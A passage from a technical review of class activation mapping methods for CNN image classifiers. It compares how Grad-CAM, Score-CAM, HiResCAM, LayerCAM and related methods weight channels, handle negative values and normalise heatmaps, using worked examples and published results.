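Other differences in scale between channels do reflect what the network computes. *Rethinking Class Activation Mapping for Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (Bae, Noh and Kim, 2020) gives the example of a bird photograph in which one channel responds to the head and another to the body. Both channels have peak activations of about 60, but the head covers fewer cells, so the mean is 2.5 for the head channel and 9.9 for the body channel. The head channel has a learned weight of 0.04 and the body channel 0.01, so each adds about 0.1 to the logit. In the class activation map, the head is about four times as bright as the body.

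Bae and colleagues consider this a flaw because a box drawn around the bright region will miss most of the bird. But the map divides the class score correctly. The head and body contribute equally to the score, and the head's contribution comes from fewer cells.

As a remedy, they replace global average pooling with a layer that averages only the cells above a certain fraction of the channel's peak, and train the network with it. For a VGG16, the share of images with both the right class and a good box rose from 37.05% to 48.53% on the CUB-200 birds and from 41.91% to 45.29% on ImageNet. Like CAM's rebuilt networks, the new network may rely on different evidence from the original.

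### A softmax over the weights

Score-CAM's algorithm passes the channels' scores through a softmax before the sum:

$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{\exp(S_k)}{\sum_j \exp(S_j)}$$

Here $S_k$ is the class score of the photograph masked with channel $k$, minus the baseline's score. The weights are all positive and add up to 1, so a channel whose mask lowers the score below the baseline still brightens the map. As with Grad-CAM⁺, the final ReLU changes nothing if the activations are non-negative.

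The size of the differences between weights depends heavily on whether $S_k$ comes from probabilities or logits. Probabilities differ by at most 1, so no weight can exceed another by more than a factor of $e$, or about 2.72. Suppose that a layer has 512 channels, one of which scores 0.9 while the rest score 0. The best channel's weight is

$$\frac{e^{0.9}}{e^{0.9} + 511} \approx 0.0048.$$

A useful channel gets about 0.5% of the total weight, and each useless channel gets about 0.2%. The heatmap is then close to the plain sum of the feature maps for any class.

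When the scores are logits, a softmax can give one channel most of the total weight. If 511 channels have equal logits and one channel's logit is 10 higher, that channel gets 97.7% of the total, and a lead of about 6.2 would give it half.

A common factor, harmless outside a softmax, is therefore no longer harmless inside it. LIFT-CAM's weights in the two-channel example are ten times those of Ablation-CAM, and their maps look identical. Neither method uses a softmax, but applying one to their weights would separate them:

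| Numbers before the softmax | Weights after the softmax | Brightness of top left relative to other cells |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 and 0.2 | 0.646 and 0.354 | 8.3 |
| 8 and 2 | 0.998 and 0.002 | about 1,615 |

Without the softmax, the ratio is 17 in both cases.

Wang and colleagues are inconsistent about which score they use. They define the network's output as a probability in their notation but call it a logit in a comment in the algorithm. They also describe the weights as "post-softmax" values, which could mean a softmax over classes or over channels. Their formal definition of Score-CAM has no softmax over channels, so the baseline would affect the weights and some could be negative.

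In one of their figures, which uses a photograph of a dog and a cat, the "tiger cat" map covered both animals when they used logits as weights, but only the cat when they used post-softmax values. Passing probabilities through a second softmax would make the weights nearly equal, so it probably would not separate the animals this clearly. They more likely used either the probabilities themselves or a softmax of the logits across channels.

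A Score-CAM heatmap can depend on whether the model returns logits or probabilities and whether the package then applies a softmax across channels, so both are worth checking. A typical PyTorch classifier returns logits, and if the code applies the softmax directly to them, a few channels can dominate the heatmap.

### Where to remove negative values

A method can remove negative values from the gradients, from the channel weights or from the finished sum. Starting from mean gradients, the two-channel example gives three different maps:

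| Step with the ReLU | Channel weights | Top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum (Grad-CAM) | −1 and 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Channel weights | 0 and 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Gradients (Grad-CAM⁺) | 0.5 and 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Actual contributions | none | 8 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Removing negative values at an earlier step never makes a cell darker before normalisation. If the activations are non-negative, and $g^k$ stands for the gradients in channel $k$, then in every cell

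$$\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k A^k\Big) \;\le\; \sum_k \mathrm{ReLU}(\alpha_k)\, A^k \;\le\; \sum_k \mathrm{mean}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(g^k)\big)\, A^k.$$

Applying ReLU to the channel weights before the sum prevents negative channels from cancelling positive ones. Suppose the class is "dog" and the photograph also contains a cat. A fur channel with a weight of 1 is active on both animals, and a cat-face channel with a weight of −2 is active only on the cat. If all these activations are 1, the sum on the cat's face is 1 − 2 = −1, which Grad-CAM's final ReLU turns into zero. Setting the negative weight to zero first would leave the cat's face as bright as the dog. Selvaraju and colleagues have this situation in mind when they attribute negative cells to other classes.

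In the Grad-CAM paper, removing the final ReLU raised the top-1 localization error on ImageNet from 59.65% to 74.98%. This is weaker support for the paper's explanation of the ReLU than it seems. The boxes enclose pixels above 15% of the map's maximum, and a ReLU can't change which grid cells exceed a positive threshold. The extra errors probably arose because negative values affected how the map was scaled or enlarged before thresholding.

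Selvaraju and colleagues also removed negative gradients at every ReLU while backpropagating through the head. Using the rule from guided backpropagation, which passes on a gradient only if it is positive and the neuron was active, lowered the error slightly, to 59.14%, but made the maps worse at separating classes. Using the rule from the older deconvolution method, which passes on any positive gradient whether or not the neuron was active, raised the error to 83.95%.

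In Lerma and Lucas's test with darkened photographs, using only positive gradients gave a class probability that was on average 1.16 times as high as Grad-CAM's with logit gradients and 1.25 times as high with probability gradients. On individual images the ratio typically varied by a factor of about two in either direction, so Grad-CAM often gave the higher probability. The test may favour maps that leave more of the photograph visible, and using only positive gradients can produce such maps by preventing cancellation.

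### Negative evidence as a map of its own

Selvaraju and colleagues propose a use for the negative part of the sum, which the final ReLU discards. They reverse the sign of all the gradients before averaging, which reverses the sign of every channel weight. The negative part of the original sum becomes positive, and the ReLU keeps only that part. They call the resulting map a counterfactual explanation, meant to highlight regions whose removal would make the network more confident in the class.

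In the two-channel example, the weights become 1 and −0.5, and the counterfactual map has 3.5 in the top left cell and zeros elsewhere, but removing that cell's activations would lower the score from 10 to 2. The errors of the mean gradient carry over to the counterfactual map, where they are more serious because they would lead the user to the opposite of the correct conclusion. Eriksson and colleagues' results on bird photographs are consistent with this, since keeping only the regions that counted against the runner-up in its logit map raised the runner-up's share of the probability.

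Clipping the gradients first doesn't solve this. Keeping only the negative gradients and reversing their signs gives channel 1 a weight of 1.5 and channel 2 a weight of zero. The top left cell is then the brightest in both the map for the class and the map against it.

### Setting negative weights to zero

Bae and colleagues set CAM's negative weights to zero to make the map cover the whole object. They observed that channels with negative weights are often active on the object itself. For instance, a channel that responds to cats' bodies has a positive weight for "cat" and a negative weight for "dog", but it also activates on dogs' bodies because they look similar. Its negative weight lowers the "dog" map's values on the dog's body, so mainly the head stays highlighted.

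One study made separate maps from the channels with positive weights and those with negative weights, then measured how much of each map's active area lay inside the object's bounding box. The two distributions were almost identical on both CUB-200 and ImageNet, which is good evidence against assuming that negative channels mark the background.

The next table gives their results for a VGG16 as percentages of images. A box counts as correct if its overlap with the true box is at least half of the total area the two boxes cover.

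| Dataset | Box correct for known class, all weights | Same, negative weights at zero | Class and box correct, all weights | Same, negative weights at zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB-200 | 53.68 | 64.30 | 37.05 | 44.15 |
| ImageNet | 59.65 | 60.44 | 41.91 | 42.39 |

The classifier stays the same, so the whole improvement comes from the boxes. According to Bae and colleagues, setting the negative weights to zero didn't brighten the background as well, because the channels with positive weights are mostly active on the object and strong enough to keep the background below the threshold.

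The gain on ImageNet is less than one point. Bae and colleagues suggest two reasons. First, the bird species share features such as feathers and wings, so the parts that distinguish them are small and the original boxes have more room to grow. Second, ImageNet photographs often contain several objects, and channels with negative weights then tend to be active on objects of other classes. The negative weights are useful in such images, as in the cat-and-dog case above.

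Setting negative weights to zero is hard to justify when the heatmap is used to check a classifier, even if the photograph contains a single object. If a dog's body activates a channel with a negative weight, it lowers the "dog" score through that channel. Without the negative weights, the mean of a CAM map equals only the part of the class score that comes from positive weights. The heatmap could then look the same for a class with a high score and for one whose positive and negative contributions mostly cancel out.

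### Local contrast normalisation

Sahar, Madni and colleagues (2026), in *One Size Doesn't Fit All*, combine several of these steps in a method called ADAPT-CAM, which sets its parameters separately for each image. They remove negative gradients and multiply each remaining gradient by the local contrast of the feature map at that cell:

$$C^k_{ij} = \frac{|A^k_{ij} - m^k_{ij}|}{\sigma^k_{ij} + 10^{-4}}$$

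Here $m$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the activations in a window around the cell. The window is larger if gradient times activation is spread over more of the image.

Sahar and colleagues add up the products over each channel to get its weight, and adjust it in two ways. The first adjustment reduces the weight if the second derivatives are large compared with the gradients, because the gradient is then a less reliable guide. The second ranks the channels and multiplies the weight of the channel ranked $r$ by $\exp(-(r-1)/K)$, where $K$ is the rank at which the cumulative contributions level off. On DenseNet-121, which has 1,024 channels in the chosen layer, $K$ was about 58 on average, so the 200th channel keeps about 3% of its weight. They then scale the weights to add up to 1, which is harmless because none of them is negative, and take the weighted sum of the original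 feature maps.

The contrast passes the rescaling test because doubling a channel's activations doubles both the numerator and, apart from the tiny constant, the denominator. The adjustment for second derivatives generally fails the test. When the activations double, the squared gradients fall to a quarter, but the second-derivative term they are compared with is multiplied by the activations and stays roughly the same in a layer with many channels.

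Contrast normalisation also favours channels whose activation varies across the window. With the whole 2×2 grid as the window, channel 2 in the two-channel example has no contrast anywhere, so its weight is zero even though it supplies 2 of the score's 10 points. In a photograph, a channel that responds evenly to grass or sky would lose weight in the same way. This may help to outline an object, but it could hide a classifier's reliance on the background. Because of the absolute value, an inactive neuron surrounded by active ones can also have high contrast and so influence the weight.

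Sahar and colleagues tested the components with DenseNet-121 on 250 ImageNet images. Insertion tracks the class probability as pixels are added in order of brightness, and deletion tracks it as they are removed.

| Version | Average drop, % (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 10.92 | 0.674 | 0.106 |
| No contrast normalisation | 18.46 | 0.644 | 0.146 |
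| Fixed window of 3 cells | 16.34 | 0.665 | 0.124 |
| Fixed window of 7 cells | 15.64 | 0.656 | 0.133 |
| No second derivatives | 17.48 | 0.624 | 0.162 |
| No reduction of lower-ranked channels | 16.16 | 0.636 | 0.153 |

Removing contrast normalisation increased the average drop more than any other change, while removing the second derivatives worsened the insertion and deletion scores the most.

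The fixed-window results are puzzling. On a 7×7 grid, the method can choose only windows of 3, 5 or 7 cells. Its choices for DenseNet-121 averaged 6.1 on a separate sample of 200 images, so it must have chosen 7 for at least 55% of them. If the 250 test images were similar, fixing the window at 7 would leave more than half of the maps unchanged, and results for the remaining images would have to worsen by more than 10 percentage points on average to explain the reported figure. The full method's average drop also differs between this test (10.92%) and the main comparison on 500 images (16.76%). The samples or settings probably differed, so the exact size of each component's effect is uncertain.

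In that main comparison, the average drop for Grad-CAM++ was 38.86%, more than twice ADAPT-CAM's. But ADAPT-CAM and Grad-CAM++ scored almost the same on insertion (0.582 and 0.578) and deletion (0.089 and 0.094). Insertion and deletion depend only on the order of the pixels, whereas the average drop also depends on how bright the map is overall. Much of ADAPT-CAM's advantage on this network may therefore come from brighter maps, with little improvement in ranking the important regions.

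## Where one weight per channel misplaces the evidence

A channel weight can scale a feature map or reverse its sign, but it can't change the map's spatial pattern. If the head uses a channel in one part of the grid but not in another, a single weight can't represent the difference. Draelos and Carin raised this objection to Grad-CAM, and it applies equally to the other pooling rules.

In the two-channel example with the fully connected head, each feature map has the same value in the top right cell and the two bottom cells. Any choice of weights therefore gives these three cells the same heatmap value, even though the top right cell contributes nothing to the score and the bottom cells contribute 1 point each. In a real layer with hundreds of channels, the errors of different maps may cancel, but none of the pooling rules includes a check for this.

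### Multiplying cell by cell

HiResCAM, the alternative that Draelos and Carin propose, leaves out the averaging. It multiplies each neuron's activation by that neuron's own gradient and adds up the products over the channels:

$$H^c_{ij} = \sum_k \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}\,A^k_{ij}$$

For the two-channel example, with $\odot$ for multiplication cell by cell, this gives

$$\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & -6 \end{pmatrix} \odot \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \odot \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 8 & 0 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

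Each cell shows its own contribution, and the contributions add up to the class score of 10. The top right cell, which Grad-CAM highlighted, is now blank.

Averaging can also give a neuron the wrong sign. *MetaCAM* (2023) notes that Grad-CAM can highlight a region with negative gradients because the channel's mean gradient is positive. HiResCAM keeps the gradients' negative sign.

Kim, Koo and colleagues (2020) had derived the same formula earlier that year in *Extending Class Activation Mapping Using Gaussian Receptive Field*. They approximated the head by a linear function of its activations, dropped the constant term and grouped the remaining terms by cell. They saw no reason to assume that the weight is the same everywhere in a channel.

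### What HiResCAM guarantees

Draelos and Carin prove that HiResCAM is exact if the head is a single fully connected layer. The class score is then

$$y^c = b + \sum_k \sum_{i,j} W^k_{ij} A^k_{ij},$$

and the gradient for each neuron is its weight $W^k_{ij}$. Grouping the terms by cell gives

$$y^c - b = \sum_{i,j} \Big( \sum_k W^k_{ij} A^k_{ij} \Big) = \sum_{i,j} H^c_{ij}.$$

Setting all the activations in one cell to zero lowers the score by exactly $H^c_{ij}$, whatever the other cells contain. The cell therefore raised the score if $H^c_{ij}$ is positive and lowered it if $H^c_{ij}$ is negative. The rearrangement is the same as in CAM, except that each cell has its own weights.

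Draelos and Carin acknowledge that the proof doesn't extend to heads with several fully connected layers or to earlier convolutional layers. In those cases, the gradient describes only the effect of small changes, and even the sign of a neuron's attribution can be wrong. For example, a head can build $y = |a - 1|$ from two ReLUs. At $a = 1.1$, gradient times activation is 1.1, so the neuron would count as strong positive evidence in HiResCAM, even though setting $a$ to zero would raise the score from 0.1 to 1.

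Part of the guarantee holds for any head. If a neuron cannot affect the score, its gradient is zero and HiResCAM assigns it zero importance. But neurons that matter can also get zero importance, because their gradients are zero when the head is saturated.

Draelos and Carin measured Grad-CAM's error on variants of ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121 that end in one fully connected layer without global average pooling. On PASCAL VOC photographs, they calculated the distance between each heatmap and the locations the network had used. HiResCAM's distance was zero, as the proof requires. Grad-CAM's average distance ranged from 0.63 for sofas to 3.03 for airplanes, both on the ResNet.

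Crowd workers also compared 250 pairs of heatmaps. For dogs, they judged the Grad-CAM region larger in 71% of answers and the HiResCAM region larger in 14%. For potted plants, they judged the Grad-CAM region larger in 22% and the HiResCAM region larger in 68%. For most classes, they also found the Grad-CAM maps smoother and more focused on the object.

When Draelos and Carin used the heatmaps to outline objects, the average overlap with the true outlines was 31.8% for Grad-CAM and 29.1% for HiResCAM on the ResNet, and 29.4% and 28.9% on the DenseNet. Grad-CAM's tendency to spread the highlighted region helps with outlining but is harmful when someone wants to check a model. In two chest scans with lung abnormalities, Grad-CAM highlighted the heart and the body wall, while HiResCAM highlighted the lungs. A radiologist who trusted the Grad-CAM maps might have wrongly rejected the model for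 relying on areas outside the lungs.

### LayerCAM

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, in *LayerCAM*, also weight each neuron separately, but they discard the negative gradients:

$$L^c_{ij} = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}\Big) A^k_{ij}\Big)$$

In the two-channel example, LayerCAM and HiResCAM give the same map because the only negative gradient belongs to a neuron whose activation is 0. If that neuron had an activation of 1, the score would fall to 4 and HiResCAM's bottom right cell would become −5. LayerCAM would still show 1 there, and its map would still add up to 10.

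Jiang and colleagues designed the method to locate objects, and a region that counts against the class may still belong to the object. They combine the coarse maps of late layers with the finer maps of early layers.

Cai objects to LayerCAM as an explanation. In his Shapley analysis, HiResCAM's values are a first approximation to each cell's share of the score. A cell should therefore be bright only if its positive and negative contributions add up to more than zero, so the ReLU belongs after the sum. I find this convincing when the goal is to check a classifier, because LayerCAM can show a cell as supporting a class when its activations lowered the score.

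### A network that ignores the bottom of the image

Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau studied the objection with networks that cannot use part of the image. In *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, they first prove a theorem about an untrained network. It has one convolutional layer with $V$ filters, a ReLU, max pooling (which keeps the highest value in each small block) and one linear layer. They set the linear layer's weights for the lower half of the grid to zero. All the other weights, including the filters, come at random from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance $\tau^2$. If $V$ is greater than 20, the expected value of the Grad-CAM map at cell $(i,j)$ satisfies

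$$\mathbb{E}\big[L_{ij}\big] \;\ge\; \frac{V-20}{\sqrt{V}}\,\sqrt{\frac{h'w'}{16\pi}}\;\frac{\tau^2}{hw}\,\lVert m_{ij} \rVert_2.$$

Here $hw$ is the number of cells before max pooling and $h'w'$ is the number after it. The last factor measures the brightness of the image patch under the filter. The same bound holds in both halves of the grid, so Grad-CAM's expected value is positive wherever the image isn't black, even where the head doesn't use it.

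The theorem shows that Grad-CAM can highlight a region that the head ignores, but not that it tends to highlight such regions more than others. Reversing the signs of all the weights in the linear layer reverses the sign of every channel weight, and both versions of the network are equally likely. Before the final ReLU, the weighted sum in each cell is therefore positive as often as it is negative, and it averages zero. The expected value after the ReLU is positive because the ReLU sets negative sums to zero.

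Their second test uses a trained network. They modified VGG16 so that its last feature maps have 14×14 cells and go directly into the first fully connected layer, and fixed that layer's weights for the bottom nine rows of cells at zero. The top five rows still receive information from much of the image, but the bottom 54 of the 224 pixel rows, or 24% of the image, cannot affect any class score. After training on ImageNet, the network had a top-1 accuracy of 66.5%, compared with 71.5% for the same network without the restriction.

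Taimeskhanov and colleagues then made two sets of 100 pictures, each with one animal in the upper part and another of the same kind in the unused strip. They made each STACK-MIX picture by joining parts of two ImageNet photographs, and each STACK-GEN picture by prompting an image generator for one animal stacked on top of another.

The error is the square root of the sum of the heatmap's squared values over the strip, as a percentage of the same quantity for the whole image. A correct map scores 0. Because the measure isn't a simple share of brightness, a useful comparison is a uniformly bright map, which would score $100\sqrt{54/224}$, or about 49.

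| Method | STACK-MIX | STACK-GEN |
|---|---|---|
| HiResCAM | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Score-CAM | 19.9 | 18.5 |
| Ablation-CAM | 21.0 | 20.8 |
| Grad-CAM | 22.7 | 21.6 |
| XGrad-CAM | 23.8 | 22.8 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 28.8 | 28.5 |
| Opti-CAM | 32.7 | 32.0 |
| Uniform map | 49.1 | 49.1 |
| EigenCAM | 51.7 | 55.8 |

Grad-CAM does much better than a uniform map, but it still highlights the strip. Its scores also vary widely between images, with a standard deviation of 13.4 on STACK-MIX. XGrad-CAM does no better, although it divides the score among channels more accurately than Grad-CAM on an ordinary VGG-16. A channel's total can be accurate and still be assigned to the wrong cells. EigenCAM's poor result is unsurprising, because it summarises the main pattern in the feature maps without using a class score.

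HiResCAM scores zero because the test is designed so that the gradients in the bottom nine rows of cells are all zero. LayerCAM was not tested, but it would score zero for the same reason.

The measure understates the error of the other methods. The head ignores nine rows of cells, but only about three and a half of them lie over the strip. If Grad-CAM highlights an ignored cell higher up, the measure doesn't count it. However, few real heads ignore most of their grid completely, so the error here is not a good estimate for an ordinary VGG-16.

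### When the methods agree

The objection does not apply if global average pooling comes directly after the layer being explained. Each channel's gradient is then the same in every cell, so averaging loses no information. Draelos and Carin show that HiResCAM gives the same heatmap as CAM and Grad-CAM if one linear layer follows the pooling, as in the standard versions of ResNet, GoogLeNet and DenseNet.

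The gradients within a channel are also equal if more layers follow the global average pooling, because those layers receive only the channel's mean. In *A Comparison of Malware Image Transformations Using Grad-CAM and Hybrid Learning Models*, Bhavikatti and Stamp (2026) converted program files to images and classified them with a MobileNetV2. Their Grad-CAM and HiResCAM maps looked nearly identical. The global average pooling at the start of the network's head is a more likely explanation than the coarse 7×7 grid, to which they attribute the similarity. A finer grid in front of the same head would not separate the two methods.

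Agreement doesn't make the maps exact. The head of this MobileNetV2 also has a hidden layer with ReLUs, so the proof for a single linear layer doesn't apply.

The objection therefore applies to heads such as those of VGG and AlexNet, and to earlier layers of any network. It also matters for object detectors, which score each predicted box separately. If a photograph contains two dogs, a single weight per channel tends to brighten both, even when the user asks about only one box. *On Thin Ice* (2025), a paper on detecting animals in aerial photographs, uses HiResCAM and LayerCAM because the animals are often small and partly hidden.

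*Spatial Sensitive Grad-CAM* (2024), designed for detectors, keeps Grad-CAM's channel weight but also multiplies each neuron by the size of its gradient, relative to the largest in the channel. In the two-channel example, this correctly makes the top right cell dark. But channel 1 keeps its weight of −1, so the top left cell, which is the most important, becomes −1.33 and the final ReLU still removes it.

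### From cells to pixels

HiResCAM has a different problem in the experiment with the unused strip. Taimeskhanov and colleagues point out that its enlarged map is always blank from pixel row 89 down, which is 61% of the image, although only the bottom 24% has no effect on the score. The map therefore leaves out 82 rows that can affect the score.

The error arises when the map is enlarged from cells to pixels. The head uses five rows of cells, whose receptive fields reach down to pixel row 170, well below the cells' own positions in the image. Bilinear interpolation, the usual way to enlarge the map, computes each pixel from the four nearest cells, so the fifth row of cells has no influence below pixel row 88.

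Grad-CAM can highlight cells in the rows in between even though the head doesn't use them. Those cells happen to lie over pixels that matter to other cells, so the heatmap marks relevant pixels only by coincidence.

A cell's receptive field includes every pixel that can affect it, but pixels near the centre usually matter more than those at the edge. The effective receptive field describes this difference. Kim and colleagues measured it for the last feature maps of VGG-16 by averaging gradients over many images. A bell-shaped curve fitted the result well, with standard deviations of about 32 pixels horizontally and 33 vertically. If a cell's sensitivity follows this curve, only about 4% of that sensitivity lies within the 16×16-pixel patch directly beneath the cell.

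Kim and colleagues therefore spread each cell's value over the image with the same curve:

$$M(x, y) = \sum_{i,j} H_{ij} \exp\Big(-\frac{(x - x_{ij})^2}{2\sigma_x^2} - \frac{(y - y_{ij})^2}{2\sigma_y^2}\Big)$$

Here $(x_{ij}, y_{ij})$ is the cell's position in the image. If the network with the unused strip had a similar spread, the influence of its fifth row of cells would fall to half at about pixel row 111 and to about 1% at the edge of the strip. The map would then cover more of the region the network can use, with little brightness in the strip.

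Their method, Extended-CAM, combines this enlargement with the cell-by-cell formula. When they masked PASCAL VOC photographs with the heatmaps, the class probability fell by 21.89% on average, compared with 46.56% for Grad-CAM. But Extended-CAM maps are wider, so they hide less of the photograph. In a fairer comparison, where every method kept exactly half of the pixels, the drops were 39.86% and 47.94%. This reduced Extended-CAM's advantage from about 25 percentage points to 8.

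A fixed curve is also only an average, so it doesn't show which pixels in the receptive field affected a cell in a particular photograph. If a cell responds to a watermark 40 pixels from the centre of its receptive field, Extended-CAM will still put the brightest point at the centre.

### Finer grids and noisy gradients

An earlier layer has smaller receptive fields and a finer grid, so its map needs less enlargement. HiResCAM and LayerCAM can use such layers without averaging away the differences between cells, but they depend on each cell's gradient. In deep networks, gradients can vary erratically between neighbouring neurons. *Relevance-CAM* (2021) attributes the noisy maps from gradient-based methods at intermediate layers to these "shattered" gradients. HiResCAM applied to the image itself becomes gradient times input, whose maps often look like white noise.

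The best argument for averaging is Cai's, that activations preserve the layout of the image more reliably than gradients do, so a method may gain by keeping the activations' pattern and using only the mean gradient. In his test on 50,000 ImageNet images with VGG-16, the average drop (lower is better) was 25.07% for HiResCAM, 22.44% for Grad-CAM++ and 20.42% for XGrad-CAM. However, maps that leave more of the photograph visible tend to score better on this measure, so the test can't show whether noise in the gradients was the reason.

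Kim and colleagues describe the averaging in Grad-CAM as a hidden form of smoothing. When they smoothed the cell-by-cell map with a standard deviation of 20 pixels, the results looked much like Grad-CAM's. They prefer explicit smoothing because the user can set the amount to match the network's receptive fields, whereas with averaging the amount depends on how the gradients vary.

In *POLY-CAM*, Englebert, Cornu and De Vleeschouwer (2022) get finer maps without gradients. They start with a map from the last layer and enlarge it to the grid of an earlier one. They then multiply it by a weighted sum of the earlier layer's feature maps, after dividing that sum by its local average. This lets the earlier layer sharpen the brightness within a region but have little effect on the region's total brightness. They repeat this until the map is as fine as the image. The channel weights come from masked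 photographs, much as in Score-CAM, but each channel still has only one weight, so the original objection still applies.

The review *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (2026) compares these methods using Englebert and colleagues' results for VGG16. It concludes that LayerCAM and Poly-CAM can improve deletion scores while keeping strong insertion scores, so a more detailed map need not be less faithful. These results come from one network and one dataset, and Englebert and colleagues warn that both measures use altered photographs unlike natural images.

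## Normalising and thresholding the finished heatmap

A weighted channel sum can have any range of values, so software usually rescales it to run from 0 to 1 before colouring it. To locate an object, the software then keeps the pixels above a threshold and draws a box around them. Neither step uses the network, but both can change the picture as much as the choice of channel weights can.

### Four normalisation rules

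Let $L$ be the finished map and $P_p(L)$ its $p$-th percentile, the value that $p$ per cent of the cells lie below. Four rules are in use:

$$\text{max: } \frac{L}{\max L} \qquad\qquad \text{min-max: } \frac{L - \min L}{\max L - \min L}$$

$$\text{PaS: } \frac{L - \min L}{P_p(L - \min L)} \qquad\qquad \text{IVR: } \frac{L - P_p(L)}{\max L - P_p(L)}$$

Max normalisation leaves zero at zero, and software usually blanks the negative cells. Min-max normalisation moves the lowest value to 0. Bae and colleagues' PaS ("percentile as a standard for thresholding") replaces the maximum with a high percentile, normally the 90th, so that a few extremely bright cells don't darken the rest. It then caps values at 1. IVR ("inferior value removal") replaces the minimum with a percentile and blanks everything below it. *Normalization Matters in Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (Kim, Choe and colleagues,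 2021) introduced IVR and compared all four rules.

The table applies them to a map with the values −1, 0, 0.1 and 0.4.

| Rule | −1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | −2.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Min-max | 0 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 1 |
| PaS, 90th percentile | 0 | 0.76 | 0.84 | 1 |
| IVR, 50th percentile | −3 | −0.14 | 0.14 | 1 |

The cell with a value of 0 counts neither for nor against the class, yet min-max normalisation displays it at 71% of the peak because a single other cell has a value of −1. If that value were −0.1, the neutral cell would appear at 20%. PaS makes the problem slightly worse because it subtracts the same minimum and then divides by a smaller number.

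Min-max normalisation can also hide evidence. In the two-channel example with the pooling head, it changes the CAM map from 9, 1, 1 and 1 to 1, 0, 0 and 0. The three dim cells supply a quarter of the class score but appear as zero. Max normalisation shows them at 0.11.

The one good argument for min-max normalisation is that adding a constant to every cell doesn't change the result. *Keep CALM and Improve Visual Feature Attribution* (Kim, Choe and colleagues, 2021) points out that adding a constant to every class's logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. If the constant is 3 and software includes it in every cell, the map above becomes 12, 4, 4 and 4. Max normalisation now shows the dim cells at 0.33 instead of 0.11, while the min-max map stays the same. The usual weighted channel sum avoids this case because it leaves biases out. But as Lerma and Lucas showed, two networks with identical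 probabilities can also differ in how their logits depend on the activations, and then the zero of a logit map is partly arbitrary.

### Why the rule affects bounding boxes

All four rules keep the cells in the same order, apart from ties among the cells that they cap or blank. For a single image, one can therefore get the same region from a max-normalised map as from a min-max map by moving the threshold. If the lowest value is negative, a min-max threshold of $t$ corresponds to a max threshold of

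$$t - (1-t)\,\frac{|\min L|}{\max L}.$$

In the example, a min-max threshold of 0.8 corresponds to a threshold of 0.3 under the other rule, and both select cells above 0.12. If the lowest value were −0.1, the same min-max threshold would correspond to 0.75. The rules give different boxes only because researchers apply one threshold to a whole dataset, and a threshold that suits one image's range may not suit another's.

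Kim and colleagues' comparison uses a measure that builds on *Evaluating Weakly Supervised Object Localization Methods Right* (2020). Let $\mathrm{BoxAcc}(\tau, \delta)$ be the share of images in which the box drawn at threshold $\tau$ overlaps the true box by at least $\delta$ of the total area they cover. Then

$$\mathrm{MaxBoxAcc}(\delta) = \max_\tau\, \mathrm{BoxAcc}(\tau, \delta).$$

This gives every method its best threshold. The revised version used here averages the results for $\delta$ = 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. For OpenImages, a dataset with object outlines, the measure is the average precision of the selected pixels.

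Kim and colleagues used VGG16, InceptionV3 and ResNet50 on three datasets to test CAM and five methods that change training so that the network uses more of the object. HaS, for instance, hides random patches of the training images, and ACoL has two branches that erase each other's most active regions. The table gives CAM's averages over the three networks, first with all channel weights and then with the negative weights set to zero, as Bae and colleagues do.

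| Rule | CUB-200 | ImageNet | OpenImages | CUB-200, no negative weights | ImageNet, no negative weights | OpenImages, no negative weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Min-max | 61.13 | 62.36 | 60.01 | 66.85 | 63.17 | 61.31 |
| Max | 62.37 | 63.50 | 61.37 | 66.54 | 62.83 | 61.17 |
| PaS | 60.23 | 63.57 | 57.21 | 65.68 | 64.68 | 57.02 |
| IVR | 64.29 | 64.18 | 60.62 | 67.45 | 63.94 | 61.04 |

When all the weights are used, IVR normalisation is best on CUB-200 and ImageNet, and max normalisation is best on OpenImages. Kim and colleagues trace min-max normalisation's poor results to "sinkholes", cells with exceptionally low values. On CUB-200, with HaS and a VGG16, nearly every image with a heatmap minimum below −0.07 got a wrong box. Because of the sinkhole, normalisation raised the other values so much that the box often enclosed the whole image.

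OpenImages has less of this problem. For VGG16, the maxima vary between images about 18 times as much as the minima on OpenImages, compared with 11 times on CUB-200. Removing negative weights eliminates both the sinkholes and the advantage of max over min-max. The best rule is then PaS on ImageNet and min-max on OpenImages. A package's default normalisation may therefore work well on one dataset but fail on another, or stop working well after an earlier step changes.

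ACoL is an exception even with all its weights, because max normalisation did slightly worse than min-max on all three datasets: 59.68 against 59.99 on CUB-200, 60.95 against 61.14 on ImageNet and 55.74 against 56.26 on OpenImages. Kim and colleagues give no reason for this.

IVR did slightly worse than min-max normalisation in 5 of the 54 combinations of method, network and dataset, so the abstract's claim of gains in every case holds only for the averages. The results also need qualifying because Kim and colleagues tuned IVR's percentile on validation images with boxes or outlines but kept PaS at its fixed 90th percentile.

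A thresholding rule that works well for localization can work badly for explanation. On CUB-200, the tuned percentiles were 45 for VGG16 and 60 for ResNet50 and InceptionV3, and the map values at these percentiles were positive. IVR therefore blanks 45% to 60% of each map, including cells that raised the class score. This tightens the box around a bird, but if a classifier relied partly on a watermark in the corner, the watermark could vanish from the heatmap.

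### Normalisation and claims of progress

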